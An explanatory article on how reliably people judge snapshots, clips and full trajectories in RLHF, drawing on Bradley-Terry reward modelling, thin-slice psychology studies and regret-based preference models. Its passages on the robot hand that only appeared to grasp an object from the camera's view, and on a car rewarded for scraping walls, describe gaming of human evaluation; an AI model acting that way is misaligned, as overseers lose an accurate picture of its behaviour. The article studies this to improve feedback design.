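# How reliably people judge isolated snapshots, short clips and full trajectories of behaviour

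## What a feedback query asks of a person

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead derives a reward from people's answers to questions about which behaviour they prefer. A feedback query is one question to a person, called an evaluator, together with the material on the screen and the available answers.

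Evaluators usually see only part of what the system did, such as one frame, a couple of seconds of video or a single chatbot reply. Training then uses their judgement as information about the system's behaviour in general. Whether the judgement is reliable enough for this use depends first on what a person could tell from the part they saw.

### One task, three views of it

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water from a kitchen counter to a table across the room, and a good run takes forty seconds.

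A snapshot is a single frame, without what came before or after. If it shows the robot in the middle of the room with the cup slightly tilted, the evaluator can see where the robot is, how it grips the cup and whether there is water on the floor. She can't tell whether the robot is moving or has frozen, or whether the tilt is getting worse or being corrected. Any water on the floor might come from an earlier attempt.

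A clip is a short continuous excerpt, which reinforcement learning papers call a segment. Two seconds of video are enough to settle the question about the tilt, and they also show the robot's speed, its heading and any liquid sloshing over the rim. They don't show whether the cup was still full when the clip began, whether the robot had already circled the sofa twice, or whether it ever arrived. A robot that walks smoothly can therefore look excellent in a clip even if it is heading for the wrong table.

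A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. The evaluator can see whether the cup reached the table and how long that took, but she still doesn't know what the camera missed, or whether the robot would have coped with someone crossing its path. She now also has to remember forty seconds of mixed behaviour and summarise it in one answer.

Time pushes designers towards the short end. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the work that set the pattern for most later systems, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Two full runs of the cup task, even side by side, would take at least forty seconds to watch. (Single frames were about as quick to compare as clips, but taught the system much less.)

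### From answers to a trained system

There is more than one way to put the question. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, distinguish evaluative feedback, where a person watches the system and reacts at once to a particular decision, from preferences, where a person looks at two behaviours and picks one. Christiano and colleagues used preferences, and their training loop has three parts, all running at the same time:

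1. The AI system acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips out of those trajectories and sends them to an evaluator, who can choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A reward model, which is a neural network that gives a score to each moment of behaviour, learns to predict the evaluators' answers. Its scores are the predicted reward in the first step.

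People have to keep giving feedback throughout training, because as the system improves, it produces behaviour that no evaluator has seen yet. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

People see very little of the behaviour. The simulated robots needed about 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, which covered less than 1% of what the systems did in training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that, for one simulated robot that learned to do backflips, an evaluator gave around 900 answers in under an hour while the system accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scored the rest unsupervised. If evaluators regularly make the same mistake, the reward model can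 therefore repeat it when scoring any behaviour that looks similar.

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r for the score of one moment (one observation and the action taken), and R(A) for the sum of r over all the moments in clip A. Then

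P(evaluator prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

For example, two clips of the cup task might each contain four half-second moments. In clip A the robot walks steadily, and the reward model scores the moments 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 3. In clip B the robot walks faster and then spills water on the floor, and the scores are 2, 2, 1 and −3, for a total of 2. The formula gives exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2)], or about 20.1 / 27.5 = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 evaluators will choose A.

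Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until such predictions match the answers as closely as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the evaluator picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and the push to rescore the clips is much stronger. A "tie" counts as half a vote for each side, and "can't tell" answers are discarded. The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so adding 10 to every moment in both clips leaves it at 73%. The answers therefore don't show whether either clip was good in absolute terms.

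### What this assumes about people

The formula is nearly a decade old and still commonly used. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists it as one of two mainstream models of preference. The other is based on regret, meaning how much a clip's actions reduce the achievable reward compared with acting optimally. Training on summed rewards assumes several things about evaluators, and later sections test each assumption against experiments.

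One assumption is that people add up the moments. In clip B, five points for brisk walking offset three points lost for spillage, and by the same addition, enough brisk walking could offset any spill. An evaluator who thinks a spill disqualifies the robot is not adding in that way.

People must also weigh the moments equally. If the spill in clip B came in the first half-second instead of the last, the total would still be 2 and the prediction wouldn't change, although a viewer may well judge a clip that ends in a puddle differently from one that shows a recovery. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their equation assumes the evaluator is indifferent to when things happen. They thought it would be just as reasonable to give later moments less weight or to estimate the weights from the data.

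Another assumption is that evaluators use only what is in the clip. The sum of the rewards inside a clip is called its partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all recent work on learning from clips assumed people judge by partial return alone. They objected that partial return omits the values of the states at the start and end of the clip. A state's value is the total future reward to expect from it if the best actions follow. A clip that stops with the cup sliding off the tray, but not yet fallen, can have the same partial return as one that stops with the cup upright, though few people would call them equal.

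Christiano and colleagues tried to make the assumption true through their instructions to contractors. They told contractors to decide only on events they witnessed in the clip and, for the Atari games, to ignore how the system had got into its situation. If a clip began after the player's death, contractors could treat it as average play. But in the same instructions, they asked contractors to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Contractors therefore had to use outside knowledge to understand a clip but not to judge it, which is fairly hard for someone answering every few seconds.

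The last assumption is that people err at random. Under the formula, wrong answers are common when two totals are close and very rare when they are far apart. Because people also misclick and lose attention, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that an answer is a coin toss. This lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. The errors still have no consistent direction, so they should average out with enough answers.

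There is some evidence that errors in people's judgments don't cancel out when their answers are averaged. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human judgments about language models and removed the evaluators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had cancelled out, the averages would have stayed roughly the same. The shift on its own doesn't establish a shared bias, because blind guessing can also pull an average towards the middle of the scale, but it does mean that more answers from the same people would not have fixed the problem.

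All of this assumes that one number per clip can represent a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies circular preferences as a violation of this assumption. An evaluator might prefer clip A to B because it is steadier, B to C because it is faster, and C to A because the robot keeps clear of the furniture. No three numbers can reproduce these preferences. The paper also notes that evaluators differ, and that pairwise choices alone can't reveal what different groups of evaluators want.

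### Reliability and validity

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests treating answers to feedback queries as survey measurements. It criticises the usual assumption that the interface either makes no difference or already brings out people's stable preferences. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. For feedback queries, judgments are reliable if they agree when the same evaluator answers again, when other evaluators answer, or when the excerpt comes from another part of the same behaviour. They are valid if they match what they are supposed to measure.

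In the cup example, suppose the question is which robot spills less. Five evaluators compare ten pairs of clips. The clips are filmed from the side, so the evaluators can't see into the cup, and the floor is out of frame. In every pair, all five choose the robot with the smoother walk. Weighing the cup before and after each clip then shows that the smoother robot lost more water in four of the pairs. The evaluators agreed on every pair but were right on six of the ten. Fifty evaluators with the same view and the same habit of choosing the smoother walk would do no better, and a majority vote would hide the problem.

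OpenAI described a similar real case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI published no agreement figures for the case, but everyone watching through that camera had the same misleading view, so agreement among them would not have exposed the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The training loop makes errors of this kind worse than ordinary mistakes, because it rewards whatever evaluators approve, including behaviour that looks right only from the camera's position.

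Evaluators can also share a misreading of the question. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that scores students' "engagement" by counting raised hands. The team will agree almost perfectly but miss every student who is quietly absorbed. Asking the same person twice doesn't catch a misreading either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Her answers are consistent and reflect a real preference, but about a different quality from the one the designer meant.

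Low agreement can mislead in the other direction, particularly with video. In the classroom recordings that Thomas and colleagues discuss, evaluators often agreed that something had happened but marked its start and end a few seconds apart. Raw agreement often exceeded 90%, but the standard statistic that corrects for chance was low. Agreement is still worth measuring, because when two evaluators give opposite answers to a question with a right answer, at least one is wrong. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers. They found that teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, but it isn't adequate for that purpose.

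### Who answers the queries now

AI systems now do much of this work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an uneven shift for language models, where the unit judged is usually one reply. AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching a model to follow instructions. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. AI judges do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people still build the benchmarks and the reference answers. How much the latest models rely on human or AI preferences is not public. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, citing the news site 404 Media, that Google and OpenAI still employ human raters.

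Cost explains much of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled comparison at about $1.30 and an AI-generated one at one to two cents. At equal spending up to $1,000, models trained on the AI-generated data did at least as well as models trained on human data. However, another AI judge evaluated the models, so the result depends on how reliable that judge was.

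The distinction between reliability and validity applies to AI raters too. Banerjee and colleagues used an AI to label their helpfulness data. It voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of its votes matched its own majority, but they did not count this as evidence that it shared human preferences. To check the separate judge that scored the finished models, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

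## Which qualities a brief clip reveals

Psychologists have studied judgments of short clips for decades, nearly always using clips of people. They use the term "thin slice" for an excerpt, usually under five minutes long, from a longer stream of behaviour. In a typical experiment, strangers watch a few seconds of a teacher or a student in conversation and rate a quality such as warmth or intelligence. The researchers then compare these ratings with a separate measure of that quality. Accuracy depends on the quality being judged at least as much as on the length of the clip, so the results are most useful to someone designing feedback queries as guidance on what to ask.

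### Whether longer clips help

The term "thin slices" comes from *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992), which pooled 38 independent results from 44 studies. Evaluators saw or heard at most five minutes of a person's behaviour. The studies compared their judgments with something outside the clip, such as whether the person was lying or how a supervisor rated a therapist. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.33 for the seven results from clips under 30 seconds, 0.39 for the sixteen from one to two minutes, and 0.45 for the four from four to five minutes, with no significant trend.

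This comparison can't show that a few seconds are as good as five minutes. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) points out that the short and long clips came from different studies, which also differed in the people on screen and the outcomes being predicted. If researchers tend to use short clips to study emotions and long ones to study personality, which is harder to judge, the comparison could hide a real benefit of longer clips.

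*Half a Minute* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1993) used three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers, taken from the beginning, middle and end of a class. Nine students who didn't know the teachers rated them on 15 qualities, including warmth, confidence and competence. The average of these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the teachers' end-of-semester evaluations from their own students. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 13 school teachers and compared the ratings with the principal's, the correlation was 0.68.

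They then cut the clips down and showed them to new evaluators. For the university teachers, the correlation was 0.44 with five-second clips and 0.71 with two-second clips. For the school teachers, it was 0.47 and 0.31 respectively. None of the differences between lengths was significant, but with only 13 teachers in each group, even a large loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.44 would run from about −0.15 to 0.80.

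This result doesn't prove that two seconds are enough, for two other reasons. Evaluators saw three clips of each teacher from different parts of the class, which gave them six seconds in total and some protection against an unrepresentative moment. The staff who chose the university teachers also deliberately picked some with good evaluations and some with bad ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

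### Eight qualities at five lengths

Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007), in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, varied both the length of the clips and the question evaluators answered. They filmed mixed-sex pairs of students getting to know each other for five minutes, then selected 30 of the students to be judged. Each of 334 evaluators watched ten of these students, with sound. Depending on their group, evaluators saw clips of 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds, or the whole conversation.

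The evaluators rated eight qualities. For the five personality traits, the standard was the average of reports from the student, friends and parents. For intelligence, it was a 12-minute test. For positive and negative affect, meaning pleasant and unpleasant emotion, trained coders described how the student behaved in the conversation itself. The researchers calculated each evaluator's correlation with the standard across the ten students and then averaged over evaluators:

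| Quality | 5 s | 20 s | 45 s | 60 s | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Positive affect | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
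| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| All eight | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

After five seconds of a clip, evaluators judged negative affect, intelligence, extraversion and conscientiousness moderately well. They did no better than chance on positive affect and agreeableness, and agreeableness was the hardest quality to judge overall.

Intelligence and conscientiousness are easier to judge from a brief clip than Ambady and Rosenthal expected in their 1992 review. They thought both would be difficult to judge because these traits show less in how a person deals with others.

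Longer clips improved judgments of some qualities but not others. Accuracy for extraversion more than doubled between five seconds and five minutes, while accuracy for intelligence didn't improve at all, so evaluators picked up what little they could about intelligence almost at once. A designer who sees no improvement with longer clips should change the question or the material, because a longer clip takes more time without making the judgments more accurate.

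Carney and colleagues concluded that 60-second clips gave the best balance between accuracy and viewing time. Watching the whole five-minute conversation was not significantly more accurate, and at 60 seconds it mattered least which part of the conversation the clip came from (a later section covers which part to use). Average accuracy rose from 0.17 at 5 seconds to 0.25 at 20 seconds, but the next 40 seconds added only 0.03, so 20-second clips may be a reasonable way to save time. The five-minute figures are rough because only 24 evaluators watched the full conversation.

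Watching for more than five minutes seems to improve accuracy only slightly. In a 1998 experiment by Blackman and Funder, as summarised by Carney and colleagues, accuracy across 100 personality items rose from 0.22 after 5 to 10 minutes of video to 0.26 after 25 to 30 minutes.

Text matters for judging chatbots, but there is much less evidence about it. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study of how excerpt length affects accuracy in written material, in which Hall and colleagues divided students' two-page personal stories into fifths. Readers judged the students' extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurately when they read more. They judged neuroticism less accurately from the whole story than from any shorter excerpt that started at the beginning, because the last fifth gave them no useful information.

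### One evaluator compared with nine

The correlations of around 0.7 in the teacher study are much higher than the 0.2s and 0.3s in the table. Much of the gap arises because Ambady and Rosenthal averaged nine people's ratings before comparing them with the standard, while Carney and colleagues scored each evaluator separately. Averaging reduces the effect of individual evaluators' quirks. In the teacher study, the mean reliability of the ratings was 0.72 for nine evaluators together and 0.24 for one alone.

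It's possible to estimate how a single evaluator would have done. For the overall score, reliability was 0.85 with nine evaluators and 0.36 with one. If their errors were independent, one evaluator's correlation with the student evaluations would be about

0.76 × √(0.36 / 0.85) ≈ 0.49

This is still higher than most values in the table, but the teachers were hand-picked and differed widely, and the score combined 15 ratings.

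Many feedback queries ask for a choice between two clips, so it helps to convert correlations into choices. If ratings and true values together follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that an evaluator puts a random pair in the right order with probability

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For the five-second average of 0.17, this gives 55%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. One evaluator who had seen five seconds of each of two students would pick the more conscientious one about 57% of the time and the more agreeable one 51% of the time. Even for extraversion after the full five minutes, the figure is only 69%. The group average in the teacher study would get 77%.

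These numbers are approximate. Evaluators in these experiments rated people one at a time, and they might do somewhat better with both clips side by side. Pairs that differ a lot are also easier to judge than random ones. Still, anyone who sends each query to a single evaluator should expect accuracy closer to 55 or 60% than to 77% on questions about character. Ambady and Rosenthal advised combining several people's judgments. Combining judgments doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by a misleading camera angle.

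Asking evaluators to rely on their gut feeling is unlikely to make them more accurate. One explanation Ambady and Rosenthal offered in 1992 for the accuracy of snap judgments was that people haven't had time to reason themselves out of them. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* (2026) tested this with 380 users of a quiz app, who made 21,739 judgments from short video introductions. They had to judge intuitively in some rounds and deliberately in others. They preferred judging intuitively but were about as accurate either way, so quick answers could save evaluators' time.

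### Observable, frequent and consistent

Murphy and Hall recommend asking three things about a quality before measuring it from a clip: whether it is observable, how often it occurs, and how consistent it is over time.

How easily a trait can be observed explains a good part of the table. In earlier research that Carney and colleagues drew on, extraversion had more visible signs than any of the other four personality traits. Agreeableness is harder to see in a first conversation, perhaps because nearly everyone is pleasant to a stranger for five minutes. The setting also matters. Murphy and Hall describe a study of preschool children by Whalen and colleagues, in which the reliability of personality ratings varied between tasks such as unwrapping an empty box and telling a story. Some tasks may have given the children little room to show how they differed. Similarly, a clip of a robot carrying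 a cup across an empty room can't show whether the robot is careful around people.

Rare behaviour is hard to judge from a brief clip, even when it is easy to see. Murphy and Hall give the example of crossed arms, which many clips will miss. If the cup robot stumbles for an instant once in a forty-second run, a random two-second clip has about a 5% chance of including the stumble. Most clips miss the stumble and make the robot look steady, while the few that include it make the robot look as if it stumbles all the time.

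In this research, a behaviour is consistent if people keep their rank from one clip to the next, so someone who nods more than most in the first minute should also do so in the fourth. Gaze and nodding are fairly consistent, both within a conversation and across settings such as job interviews and medical visits. Speaking time is not, even though speech is frequent and easy to observe. In four sets of recordings that Murphy and Hall discuss, how much someone spoke in one slice did not predict reasonably well how much they spoke in another slice of the same interaction. This is probably because people take turns, so a clip of someone saying nothing may show a quiet person or a talkative one who is listening.

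Broad impressions can be consistent too. In 15-minute medical interviews, ratings of rapport from three one-minute clips had correlations between 0.60 and 0.82. Murphy and Hall warn that these figures may be too high if the same raters watched the three clips in a row and carried over their first impression.

How much footage is enough depends on the behaviour. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (Murphy, Hall and colleagues, 2019) tested how well six behaviours predicted other facts about the people and their conversations. Measurements from one minute of footage predicted somewhat worse than those from the full five, but two minutes did nearly as well for five of the six behaviours. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* (Burgess, Costantini and colleagues, 2023) compared clips of one to four minutes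 with five-minute recordings of parents and babies. Shorter clips were often adequate, but this varied considerably between behaviours.

### When three minutes point the wrong way

All these examples concern how much of something a person does. It is harder to judge from a clip how one person responds to another, as a study of mothers playing with their deaf children shows. *Thin Slice Sampling of Video Footage for Mother/Child Interaction* (James, Wadnerkar and colleagues, 2012) analysed 18 minutes from each of seven play sessions, frame by frame, to find out whether a mother tended to look or speak within three seconds after her child looked at her or made a sound. The measure, the log odds ratio, is positive if the mother is more likely to look or speak in those seconds than at other times, and negative if she is less likely.

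In all seven sessions, some slices of three or six minutes gave the opposite sign from the full 18 minutes. Someone who watched only one of those slices could have concluded that a responsive mother tended not to respond. Nine-minute slices came close to the full result, especially the first nine minutes. The researchers couldn't calculate the measure for some short slices because the response never occurred in them, most often when the behaviour was rare.

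An invented example shows how easily the sign can change. Suppose that the three-second windows after a child's sounds add up to 180 seconds of an 18-minute session, and the mother starts speaking in 18 of those seconds. In the other 900 seconds, she starts speaking 54 times. The log odds ratio is

ln[(18/162) / (54/846)] ≈ +0.55

so she is responsive. An average three-minute slice would contain 30 seconds of these windows, with 3 responses, and 150 other seconds with 9 utterances. If a slice happens to contain only 1 response instead of 3, the result is

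ln[(1/29) / (9/141)] ≈ −0.62

By chance alone, nearly one slice in five would contain one response or none. James and colleagues looked at several slices and four combinations of behaviours in each session, so it would have been surprising to find no reversals. The result shows that one short slice is a poor basis for a conclusion about one mother and child, and an equally poor one for deciding whether a robot reacts to people who step into its path. It doesn't show that most short slices are misleading.

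Hirschmann, Kastner-Koller and colleagues (2017) reported more encouraging findings in another study of mothers and children, *Reliable and Valid Coding of Thin Slices of Video Footage*. Ten minutes from the middle of a session gave the same results as the remaining 40 or so. But their slices were longer, and they rated the overall quality of the interaction on a standard scale instead of timing individual responses.

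### Counting and rating

After choosing a behaviour that suits a clip, the designer has to choose how evaluators record it. For example, they could count a person's smiles, time them, or give a single rating for how much the person smiled. *How Long?* (Murphy, Ruben and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in five sets of recordings, using trained coders and clips of two or three minutes. Durations and ratings of gaze correlated at 0.82 on average, counts and durations of smiles at 0.74, and counts and ratings of gestures at 0.68.

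Nods were less clear. Counts and ratings correlated at 0.58 on average, but the correlations in the three sets of recordings were 0.80, 0.51 and 0.30. The lowest came from 70 men presenting themselves to a virtual audience. People usually nod to agree with a speaker, but these men were the speakers, so the few movements that coders saw may have been ambiguous.

A quick rating can often replace a slow count of simple visible behaviour, which helps with feedback queries, where a count would take too long. This conclusion doesn't extend to broad qualities such as friendliness, which Murphy and colleagues did not test. Agreement between two ways of measuring the same clip also doesn't show that the clip represents the rest of the recording.

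Counts of specific behaviours can also miss what an overall impression captures. In the university half of the teacher study, Ambady and Rosenthal had two students count such behaviours in the clips. The number of smiles correlated with the teachers' evaluations at only 0.20 and the number of nods at 0.38, compared with 0.76 for the overall impression. Fidgeting with the hands was an exception, at −0.70. The researchers suggested that a smile can be warm or condescending, and that an evaluator who sees the whole person can tell which, even if she can't explain how.

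### What counts as a correct judgment

The main objection to these findings is that some standards of accuracy, such as students' evaluations of their teachers, are themselves impressions. If students and strangers both believe that good teachers are confident and lively, their ratings will agree whether or not anyone learns more from such teachers. Friends and parents who report on a person could also share stereotypes with strangers. According to Murphy and Hall, researchers have not yet explored how the choice of standard affects measured accuracy.

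Ambady and Rosenthal accepted in 1992 that stereotypes probably play a part, and argued that some contain a kernel of truth, partly because people come to behave as others expect. An adult with a baby face may become less dominant after years of being treated as harmless. A judgment based on the face would then be accurate for a reason that has little to do with reading behaviour.

There is good evidence that these judgments reflect more than stereotypes. Some studies check them against standards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In deception experiments, the researchers know who is lying, and the 16 deception results in the 1992 review averaged 0.31. Carney and colleagues used an intelligence test as their standard. Appearance also explained little in the teacher study. When Ambady and Rosenthal adjusted for how attractive the university teachers looked in a still frame, the correlation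 only fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

Brief clips carry information, but probably less than the most famous results suggest. Correlations with the lie-detection and intelligence standards were between about 0.2 and 0.3. Carney and colleagues also warn that researchers often call judgments accurate when they are only better than chance, which can be true even when the correlation is very small. Where possible, a designer should use a standard that doesn't rest on impressions, such as the weight of the robot's cup.

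### From people to AI systems

The correlations for extraversion or intelligence shouldn't carry over to a robot or a chatbot. One explanation Ambady and Rosenthal proposed is that people had to recognise anger, fear and dominance quickly to survive. People have had no comparable practice with machines, and a robot's hesitation may come from a slow processor rather than doubt. The idea that people grow into stereotypes doesn't apply to machines either.

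First impressions, even of people, are less dependable when the person is trying to create a particular impression. *Psychological assessment in forensic settings* (2026) lists this among the factors that affect accuracy and gives the example of defendants who exaggerate a disorder to avoid prosecution. Training a system on evaluators' approval can have a similar effect without any intention on the system's part, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

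The three criteria are a better guide because they concern how well an excerpt represents a longer recording, and that question is the same no matter who or what was recorded. The table applies them to some judgments a designer might ask for. Its entries are inferred from research on people, not measured in AI systems.

| Judgment about the AI agent | Observable? | Frequent? | Consistent? | Inferred use of a short clip |
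|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smoothly a robot walks | Yes | Constant | Usually, on similar ground | Good; a few seconds should do |
| Whether it holds the cup level | Yes, if the camera shows the cup | Constant | Less so on turns and near obstacles | Good with several clips |
| How polite a chatbot's writing is | Yes | In most sentences | Fairly, until a user becomes difficult | Good for ordinary conversations |
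| How much of the time a robot stands idle | Yes | Varies | No; depends on the stage of the task | Poor; measure the whole run |
| Whether it slows down for people | Only when someone is nearby | Rare | Unknown without many encounters | Poor unless clips show many encounters |
| Whether it spills or collides | Yes, from the right angle | Rare | No | Poor; search the whole run |
| Whether a coding agent tests its work | Yes, in the full log | A few times per task | Varies with the task | Poor; read the log |
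| Whether a chatbot is honest | Not from its manner | Unclear | Unclear | Very poor; check its claims against facts |

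## What people mean when they prefer one clip to another

An evaluator's preference between two clips can be ambiguous even when they show everything she needs, because "Which do you prefer?" has more than one meaning. She may be judging what happened in each clip, how good a position the agent has reached, or how well it acted. She rarely says which, so whoever designs the training algorithm has to assume one.

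Suppose the cup robot loses one point every second until it reaches the table, and nothing else affects its score. Two clips each last two seconds. In the first, the robot stands idle, ten seconds' walk from the table. In the second, it starts thirty seconds' walk away and walks straight towards the table.

| What the evaluator judges | Idle robot | Walking robot | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
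| What happened (partial return) | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| The position reached (partial return plus end value) | −2 − 10 = −12 | −2 − 28 = −30 | Idle robot |
| How well it acted (regret, where lower is better) | 2 | 0 | Walking robot |

Three attentive evaluators could give three different answers without any of them making a mistake. Their disagreement would look like noise to a designer who checked for it, but adding more evaluators wouldn't remove it.

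### How to calculate regret

The last two rows of the table depend on state values as well as on the rewards inside the clip. The idle robot's state has a value of −10 because the robot would lose ten more points even on the shortest route.

Knox and colleagues calculate regret, the achievable reward lost through a clip's actions, one step at a time. Write V for the value of a state and r for the reward of a step. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of one step is

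V(state before) − [r + V(state after)]

A clip with two steps passes through three states, s0, s1 and s2. Adding up the regret of both steps gives

[V(s0) − r1 − V(s1)] + [V(s1) − r2 − V(s2)] = V(s0) − [r1 + r2 + V(s2)]

The value of the middle state cancels. The same happens in a clip of any length, which leaves

regret = start value − (partial return + end value)

The idle robot could have finished with a score of −10. It has lost two points and must lose ten more to finish, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 10) = 2. The walking robot could have finished with −30. It has lost two points and must lose 28 more, so its regret is 0. A clip without mistakes always has a regret of 0, however bad the situation was when it began.

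Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In clip A, the car drives from a safe position towards the wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In clip B, a crash is close when the clip begins, but the car escapes with a scrape. With invented numbers, a crash might cost 50 points and a scrape 5:

| Clip | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
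|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 |
| B: escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

Clip B starts at −5 because a scrape was the best outcome still available. Clip A has a partial return of 0 because the crash comes after the last frame.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these numbers into predicted choices. With partial return, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

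exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(−5)] ≈ 0.99

Knox and colleagues instead put negative regret into the same formula. The probability of choosing A is then exp(−50) / [exp(−50) + exp(0)], which is practically zero. They expected most readers to prefer the car that escapes.

If evaluators do choose B, an algorithm that assumes partial return has to assign scores that give B the higher total, even though B contains a scrape. It could lower the score for speeding towards walls, which would be roughly right. But it could also raise the score for scraping them, and the car might then learn to steer towards walls and scrape them.

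### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which formula fits real choices, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game with known rewards on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses one point for an ordinary move and two for a move on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks take one away.

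The researchers explained the rewards to people in dollars and let them drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Because the researchers knew every reward, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better.

Both models were scored with the same kind of penalty that trains a reward model, where lower is better. On choices held back for testing, the average penalty was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return. Giving both clips a 50% chance every time would score 0.69. In terms of probability, the regret model typically gave about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return model about 54%. Regret was the better model, but both predicted individual answers poorly.

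The gap might also be smaller in ordinary use, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included more pairs on which the two models disagree than a random selection would contain.

In a separate analysis of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence that people consider more than the events in a clip.

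All these results come from people who understood the game well. Of 143 participants, 58 did badly on a comprehension test, and another 35 at some point preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The researchers removed both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Paid evaluators on a real project may resemble the 93 people the researchers excluded.

Knox and colleagues also tested the idea that people judge a clip by where it ends and ignore where it started. Reward functions learned on this assumption performed no better, and sometimes worse, than those based on regret. This suggests that people make some allowance for a bad start, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns the trained behaviour, not people's choices.

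### Praise for improvement

Earlier experiments on teaching had cast doubt on the idea that people attach a fixed reward to each event. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. After every step, participants gave feedback with a slider that ran from an electric shock (−50) to treats (+50).

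The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk straight through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the last round, all three groups saw it take the detour. The first step of that round was identical for everyone, but people judged it by whether it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. On average, they rewarded it after bad behaviour (+9.8) and punished it after earlier detours (−18.3) or perfect runs (−10.8).

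Regret can't explain this result, because the detour falls equally far short of the best route in all three groups. MacGlashan and colleagues instead modelled the feedback as an advantage, which compares an action with what the learner usually does:

advantage = expected reward after this action − expected reward from the learner's usual behaviour

For example, if the detour is worth 6 points, taking it has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually earns 2 and −2 for a dog that usually earns 8. This kind of feedback also fades as the learner improves, because a good action stops being better than usual.

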